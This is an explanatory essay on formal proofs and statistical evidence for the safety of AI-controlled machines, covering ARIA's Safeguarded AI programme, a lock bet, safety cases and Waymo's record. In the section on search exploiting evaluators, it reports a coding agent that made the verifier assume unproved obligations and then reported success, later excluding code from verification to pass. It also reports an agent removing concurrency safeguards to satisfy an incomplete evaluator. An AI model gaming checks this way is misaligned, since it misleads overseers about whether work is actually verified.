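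A proof from an untrusted system needs no trust because it is easy to check. Ammann hopes to extend this advantage to machines controlled by neural networks. An AI system would search for a barrier certificate or something similar, which is often the hardest part of a proof, and a small trusted program would check the result. But the program would check the certificate only against the world model. Checking the world model against the world requires measurements, which is the main difference between AI's help with proofs and its help with models.

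AI can make some measurements cheaper by choosing informative experiments or running laboratory robots day and night, but it can't always make them faster. For example, a fatigue test of ten million cycles at ten cycles a second takes more than eleven days, no matter how capable the AI is.

Robotics already has this imbalance. Li and colleagues argue that AI now writes robot programs easily, while good evidence about what those programs do remains hard to get. In one system they describe, AI-written training environments cost about 15 dollars in language model fees, but testing them took about 24 hours on eight graphics processors, all in simulation. The evidence can also be wrong. About a quarter of another system's failed attempts involved a success test that contradicted the instruction or required something the instruction had left out.

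However, good feedback helps AI systems a lot. Li and colleagues cite one whose average success rate on a set of simulated tasks rose from 14 to 62 per cent after it gained detailed records of its own failures and a library of past repairs. Similar progress on real machines seems likely wherever trials are safe and quick, but trials involving a new virus or a rare kind of crash are slow and dangerous.

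### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme initially focused on physical machines. According to Ammann, under its original thesis of early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped these demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a framework that lets others verify the AI's safety.

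In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, the programme stopped a funding call for a team to develop specialised AI for use with its tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then director, explained that AI was improving faster than he had expected and that many of the necessary abilities would probably "come online soon by default". He had also thought it more likely than not that he would reject every applicant. The programme moved £18 million to its mathematical tools and widened their intended use beyond controlling physical machines to include software, computer hardware and other fields.

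Later results suggest that he was right about specialised AI. Philipp used ordinary coding agents and saw no change in quality when he switched to another company's model. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes giving whole theorems about concurrent programs, which are hard to verify, to a coding tool that nobody had adapted for proofs.

The programme then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical machines and turned to cybersecurity. The work on physical machines had been meant to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that would be much less risky than a general chatbot. The programme, which Ammann now directs, explained that rapid progress had refuted the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Her thesis of May 2026 adds that an early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the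 programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Dalrymple also cited the faster results possible in information technology and the need to protect internet-connected water systems and power grids from AI-assisted attacks.

None of these documents says that proofs about physical machines turned out to be infeasible. ARIA says that its conviction in the vision "remains unchanged", the first round of physical projects continues, and Ammann still plans to move on to fields such as energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. The change should therefore not be read as a concession to Dickson. But the programme is due to end in late 2027, and it will probably produce less evidence than planned about the kind of machine on which Dickson and the programme's founders disagree.

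Ammann's programme is funding eight new projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, the things people have to trust will increasingly be the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme therefore develops ways to show reviewers the edge cases and hidden assumptions in a specification. She also leaves open how much AI can help if it becomes less reliable or harder to steer.

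### A bet about a lock

In 2024 Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber listed projects that might show that the plan he and Tegmark had proposed could work. One was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds thought that this project captured the whole disagreement, and he offered to bet against it. Omohundro declined, saying that he was arguing that people should do such projects and not that they would. One of Dalrymple's co-authors on the guaranteed safe AI paper accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. The terms are:

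- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has a formally verified design for a mechanical lock, if the verification doesn't show that the lock is unpickable, or if fewer than three matching copies exist.
- If such locks do exist, his opponent wins at the end of 2027 if experts have made credible attempts to pick one and failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if an expert succeeds.
- If it is unclear whether anyone made the lock, or nobody makes a credible attempt to pick it, each side gives half its stake to charity.

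The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the people trying to pick the lock may study it in advance. As of early October 2026, the bet is still open, the first deadline is less than three months away, and no verified design seems to have appeared.

At these odds, the bet makes sense for Hatfield-Dodds only if he thinks he has at least a 91 per cent chance of winning, while his opponent needs only a 9 per cent chance. His opponent could therefore take the bet while thinking a verified lock unlikely. If Hatfield-Dodds wins at the first deadline, that would be only weak evidence that such a lock is impossible, because he also wins if nobody tries to make one. A lock that was built and then picked would be much more informative, especially if the picker used a method that the proof did not cover.

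People discussing the bet soon ran into the requirement gap. One asked whether using a strange custom-made device would count as picking, and another answered that finding a good definition was a large part of the task. In May 2026 Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) described how someone had beaten a lock reputed to be unpickable. The report gives no indication that the lock had a formal proof. A reader objected that an unpickable lock is easy to make, since it only has to be impossible to open once locked. Such a lock would satisfy a carelessly written specification.

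### Search finds what the evaluator leaves out

An AI system that tries thousands of designs will tend to find that sort of answer. In the 1990s the software engineer Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to write control programs for a cable that stops landing aircraft. His simulator gave high scores to programs that put little stress on the aircraft and its pilot. Some programs got perfect scores by braking so violently that the calculated force became too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, which the simulator treated as a very gentle landing. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, collects this case and similar ones.

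A human designer would have been very unlikely to exploit that flaw by accident. Suppose only one design in a million exploits a given error in a simulator. If engineers build one design without regard to the error, the risk is one in a million. If an AI system tries a million designs at random, the chance that at least one exploits the error is about 63 per cent, and the system will choose that design if it gets the best score.

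Searching through many designs gives misleading results even when the simulator has no such dramatic flaw. Suppose 1,000 braking systems would all stop a real car in 35 m, and the simulator's errors average zero but vary randomly from design to design with a standard deviation of 1 m. The design with the best simulated result will appear to stop the car in about 31.8 m, although it is no better than the others. Choosing the best result selects the design whose stopping distance the simulator underestimates most.

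A sound proof is harder for an AI's search to exploit than a simulation is, because it rules out every counterexample within the model. The search can still find designs that pass only because the model omits something. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that speeds up a program by removing the safeguards that stop two parts of it from changing the same data at once. The evaluator accepts the change because its model doesn't include the workload in which the two parts collide. Adding more AI reviewers doesn't remove the risk if they all rely on the same incomplete model.

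Omohundro recognized the problem for physical structures. Engineers have good models of how steel beams bend, but an adversary might interfere with the beams' manufacture so that they fail in ways the models exclude. He concluded that formal models must also cover the ways someone could make their assumptions false. This is good advice for known kinds of attack, but the list of attacks can also be incomplete.

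Sometimes an agent bypasses the check. When Philipp's agent could not prove some of its obligations, it used a command that told the verifier to assume them, then reported success. A reviewer noticed, and Philipp banned the practice. The agent later got a similar result by excluding parts of the code from verification. He could not ban all exclusions, because some code, such as the part that communicates with the network, has to stay outside the proof. In July 2026, test environments that evaluators had assumed were isolated turned out not to be.

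How much this matters for a physical machine depends on which assumptions the AI can affect. The proof about the heated tank holds no matter how much the AI searches if the heater physically cannot produce more than 500 watts, but it gives no protection if that limit is only a number in a file the AI can edit.

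## How much confidence a proof adds to a deployed system

The owner of the heated tank wants to know how likely the liquid is to overheat. The proof alone isn't enough to determine this, because the heater may exceed the power limit assumed in the proof. A short calculation combines the proof's result with the chance that its assumptions are wrong.

Let H mean that the machine does harm during some period, and let A mean that all the proof's assumptions hold throughout it. If harm occurs, the assumptions either held or didn't, so

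P(H) = P(H and A) + P(H and not A).

The first term equals P(H given A) × P(A), which is at most P(H given A). The second is at most P(not A). Therefore

P(H) ≤ P(H given A) + P(not A).

Suppose someone proves that the chance of harm is at most 10⁻⁹ if certain assumptions hold, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that at least one of them fails. The overall chance of harm is then at most about 0.001000001, because the proof sets no limit on harm when an assumption fails. Proving a limit of 10⁻¹² instead would lower this overall bound by about one part in a million, whereas evidence that halved the estimated chance of a failed assumption would roughly halve it.

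The real risk may be much lower, because a false assumption often does no harm. A wet road doesn't matter to a car that meets no obstacle. If a false assumption leads to a crash only 1 time in 50, the risk is about 1 in 50,000. But the 1-in-50 figure has to come from experience or from another model that includes wet roads.

A 1 in 1,000 chance can also mean two things. The road may be too slippery on one trip in 1,000, or the engineers may think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have misunderstood the brakes on every car they make. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) calls the first aleatory uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. The bound for a single trip is the same in both cases, but slippery roads would cause occasional crashes, while the brakes would probably cause none and could cause thousands if the engineers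 are wrong. More brake tests would reduce the doubt about the brakes but not the risk from slippery roads.

### Assumptions that fail together

The chance that at least one assumption fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing, whether or not the failures are independent. If each of the braking proof's seven assumptions fails on 1 trip in 10,000, at most 7 trips in 10,000 involve a failed assumption. If they all fail on the same trips, the figure is 1 in 10,000, so a proof that needs every assumption applies on more trips when the failures coincide.

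When a design needs only one of several safeguards to work, it is less reliable if the safeguards fail from the same cause. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. If fog causes all the failures and blinds both sensors, both miss one obstacle in 1,000.

Such figures describe how often assumptions fail when nobody is trying to make them fail, so they are unusable when there is an adversary, such as someone using Rowhammer. P(not A) then depends mostly on how likely a capable attack is, and past attacks are a poor guide to that. An attacker also needs to break only the weakest assumption, so strengthening the other six may achieve nothing.

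### How long a test has to be

Testing might seem to avoid these difficulties, since it examines the real machine. If a machine fails at a constant rate r per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−rt). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below r, testers need enough failure-free hours to bring this chance down to 5 per cent, which gives

t = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r.

Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets aviation's usual target of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying without a break would need 340 years. If one failure occurred during the test, the total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

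In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires. Extrapolating from the falling number of faults found during debugging doesn't help enough. Running several separately written versions of a program doesn't either, because experiments can't show that the versions fail independently. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding safety level, yet recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

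Littlewood and Rushby think random testing can give convincing evidence of failure rates as low as about one in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the system has to act. By the formula above, this takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. The result also assumes that each kind of demand is as common in testing as in real use, and that the testers can reliably tell a correct response from a wrong one.

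Road deaths are more common than catastrophic aircraft failures, but still too rare to assess by testing before release. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher.

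### The record of driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have been over the same distance, which implies about three such crashes instead of about 58. They were also in 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused any reported injury.

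The comparison uses police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where the taxis drive most. Waymo corrects the human figure for all injuries to include the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It doesn't correct the human figure for serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are. It counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault.

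Waymo produces these figures about its own product, but it bases them on crash reports that federal rules require and publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Three crashes is a small number, but if crashes occur at random, the true rate is very probably below 0.03 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. Errors in the comparison would have to be very large to explain that difference.

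The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result and gives no separate figure for deaths. At the average American rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths, so a safer driver and an average one could easily have similar totals. A single death would raise Kalra and Paddock's requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Waymo also cites a study that reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Waymo's software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how accurately the simulator represents the cars and the people in them.

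Waymo has thus earned considerable confidence without a strong guarantee, but predicting future safety from its record also requires assumptions. The record combines many software versions, and the next one may behave differently. The cities get little or no snow, and Waymo could not adjust the comparison for time of day. Cars that share software can also share a fault. *Science of Safe AI* points out that one bad driver does less harm than a whole fleet making the same unsafe choice. A fault that affects every car at once, but only once in ten years, could easily be missing from the record so far.

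### The probability of perfection

Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so its developers had to show only that it fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. If it also failed on 1 demand in 1,000, both systems would fail together more often than the one in a million given by multiplying the two figures, because experiments have shown that separately developed systems tend to fail on the same difficult cases.

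One of the two authors of Littlewood and Rushby's paper had worked on the assessment of Sizewell B, and the paper offers a way around this problem. For the simple system, it replaces the probability of failure with the probability of imperfection. A perfect system, in this sense, never has a critical failure, however long it runs. Let p be the probability that the complex system fails on a given demand, and q the probability that the simple system is imperfect. Both systems can fail together only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect. Imperfection is a fact about the whole design, the same on every demand, so if p and q are known, it gives no information about whether the complex system will fail this time. Therefore

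P(both fail) ≤ p × q.

If the complex system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when called on, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the simple system is imperfect, the chance that both fail together is at most 1 in 100,000. This holds even if an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does.

A formal proof can lower q considerably, but not to zero, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat a valid proof as evidence of perfection rather than as perfection itself.

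The two systems may also share a sensor, or their designers may have misunderstood the same requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for such common causes:

P(both fail) ≤ C + p × q.

Like the bound on harm, this takes a figure that is valid only if there is no doubt about what everything else relies on, and adds that doubt to it. British assessors commonly reject any claimed failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, and Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000, for C. With the figures above, the total is 2 in 100,000. A proof that made q a hundred times smaller would reduce the total only to just over 1 in 100,000.

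They hope a cautious value of C also covers the case where an assessor sees the complex system fail and starts to doubt the simple one. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues return to this problem in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, because an assessor's beliefs about the two systems are generally not independent. Both p and q are estimates, and multiplying them can understate the risk if the same mistake makes both too low.

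Sensors are a common weak point. In 2008 an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, suddenly pitched down, injuring more than 100 people, because its software mishandled false spikes in the readings of the wing's angle to the airflow. Littlewood and Rushby note that this software had no separately designed backup. Sensor faults can also cause failures in a car where a verified switch supervises a neural network. If the network fails to brake in 1 emergency in 1,000 and the switch has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, p × q is 1 in 100,000. But if both rely on a camera that misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, C alone is 1 in 1,000, and the switch adds little.

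Zhao and colleagues' *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* points out that claims about the probability that a system is perfect also help in assessing whether a single system will ever fail. A system that fails on 1 demand in 10,000 has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 demands without failing, whereas one with a 99 per cent chance of being perfect has at least a 99 per cent chance of getting through any number.

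A proof can add a lot to the confidence gained from testing. Suppose an engineer knows nothing about a system and considers every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. After 10,000 demands without a failure, the engineer should still put the chance of a failure in the next 10,000 at about 50 per cent. Now suppose that a proof, together with evidence for its assumptions, had made the engineer 90 per cent sure before the test that the system was perfect. After the same test, the chance of a failure in the next 10,000 demands is at most 2.6 per cent, whatever failure rate an imperfect system would have. This result depends on the 90 per cent being justified.

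### Safety cases

Engineers usually present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They start by listing the events to avoid and how often each is tolerable. The standard for an airliner's worst failures is that none should be expected during the working life of all aircraft of that type. Engineers then divide the claim that the system is safe enough into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. A proof can support one of these, and its assumptions become further claims that need evidence.

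The table shows part of a safety case for a car whose braking proof assumes a deceleration of at least 4 m/s². The probabilities are made up and apply to a single emergency stop.

| Assumption | Evidence | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes slow the car by at least 4 m/s². | Track tests on wet and dry roads, brake inspections and a ban on driving in frost | 1 in 10,000 |
| The distance reading is at most 10 per cent too long. | Tests against surveyed distances by day, at night and in fog | 1 in 1,000 |
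| No new obstacle appears within the stopping distance. | Traffic records | 1 in 2,000 |
| The controller makes a decision at least every 0.1 seconds. | Timing analysis of the program on its actual chip | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The processor and memory work as described. | The manufacturer's failure records | 1 in 10,000,000 |

The chances add up to a bound of about 1 in 625, and the distance reading accounts for more than 60 per cent of it. Making that reading ten times as reliable would cut the bound by more than half. A perfect proof about the controller's timing would lower the bound by less than a tenth of a per cent.

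The total covers only the assumptions that someone listed, and people can fill in such a table without much thought. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

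The parts of a safety case can also contradict each other. Zou warns that simulators, run-time monitors and safety cases may each interpret uncertainty, operating limits or acceptable risk differently. For example, the proof may assume braking of at least 4 m/s² on wet roads while the monitor raises an alarm only below 3 m/s², and each might look correct to the people who wrote it.

Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a new version is ready, and its crash record to check that decision later. This division is sensible because a new version has no crash record until cars running it are on the road.

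Aviation regulators give credit for proofs without putting a probability on them. Their main guidance for aircraft software, DO-178C, sets stricter objectives for software whose failure would have worse consequences. It gives no guidance on models that predict software reliability, and *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes its explanation that these models "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

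DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the aviation software standard DO-178C, allows manufacturers to meet some of the standard's objectives with formal proofs instead of reviews or tests. They must show that the method never reports a property as true when it may be false, and they must describe and justify every assumption. They must still run tests on the actual computer. Airbus had already replaced some tests of individual program units with proofs for the A380. Under these rules, manufacturers get credit for the specific property a proof establishes, but the process doesn't show how much the proof lowers the risk of a crash.

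### Proofs of a low failure rate

Nora Ammann says critics of guaranteed safe AI present a false choice between complete certainty and mere estimates. Proofs come in different strengths, and the world model can include ranges and probabilities. For instance, a proof could show that a tank's probability of overheating is at most one in a million per year.

There are useful results between the two extremes, but a proven probability that the tank overheats would be conditional on the world model, which has to state how often the thermostat sticks or the cooling fails. The owner still has to add the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 and the proven probability is much smaller, the total is about 1 in 1,000, the same as for a proof that the tank never overheats.

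Ammann also values proofs because they can convince people who don't trust each other. A rival company or government can check a proof for itself, and cryptography may let it do so without seeing confidential details. This is an advantage over a safety record, which is only as reliable as its data. However, the advantage applies only to the proved part of the bound, because the rival still needs to trust somebody's measurements of the thermostat or make its own.

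He et al., who argue for proving that a robot's failure rate is below a threshold, combine proofs and statistics more directly. They would prove the robot safe in every situation where this is feasible, then use statistics to show that failures are rare enough in the rest. Suppose a proof covers all but 1 in 1,000 of the situations a robot meets, and the target is at most one failure in a million situations overall. The robot may then fail in up to 1 in 1,000 of the remaining situations. Showing this takes about 3,000 random tests of those situations without a failure, instead of about 3 million across all situations. This reduction depends on the proof really covering 99.9 per cent of what the robot meets.

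How much such savings matter depends on the threshold. He and colleagues cite a target of one failure per 10,000 items for robots that handle goods. A warehouse could test that directly with about 30,000 items. For aircraft or cars, developers have to run most of the tests in simulation, and the paper gives a condition under which the results apply to the real machine. For situations outside the proof, the failure rate is below the threshold θ if

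f + e₁ + e₂ + e₃ < θ.

Here, f is the share of simulated situations in which the robot fails, and e₁ is the error from simulating only a limited number of situations. Both are conditional on the simulator. The other two terms measure how much the failure rate changes because the simulated robot (e₂) and the simulated surroundings (e₃) differ from the real ones. More simulation can make e₁ arbitrarily small, but e₂ and e₃ require real-world data, and He et al. acknowledge that both are hard to calculate. If θ is one in a billion, e₂ and e₃ must each be smaller than that.

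Several methods can reduce the number of simulations needed, including importance sampling. A simulator might produce icy roads 1,000 times as often as they occur in reality, then count each failure on ice as a thousandth of a failure. This finds rare failures much faster, but the weight of a thousandth depends on an estimate of how common ice is. If ice is ten times as common as estimated, the calculated risk from ice is a tenth of the true risk.

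The condition also has no term for mistakes in the proved part, because it assumes the robot never fails there. If the proof covers dry floors and the robot mistakes a wet floor for a dry one, it can fall in a situation that its developers had counted as safe and never tested. A complete bound has to include the chance of such a fall, which the developers can estimate only by checking how often the robot is wrong about real floors.
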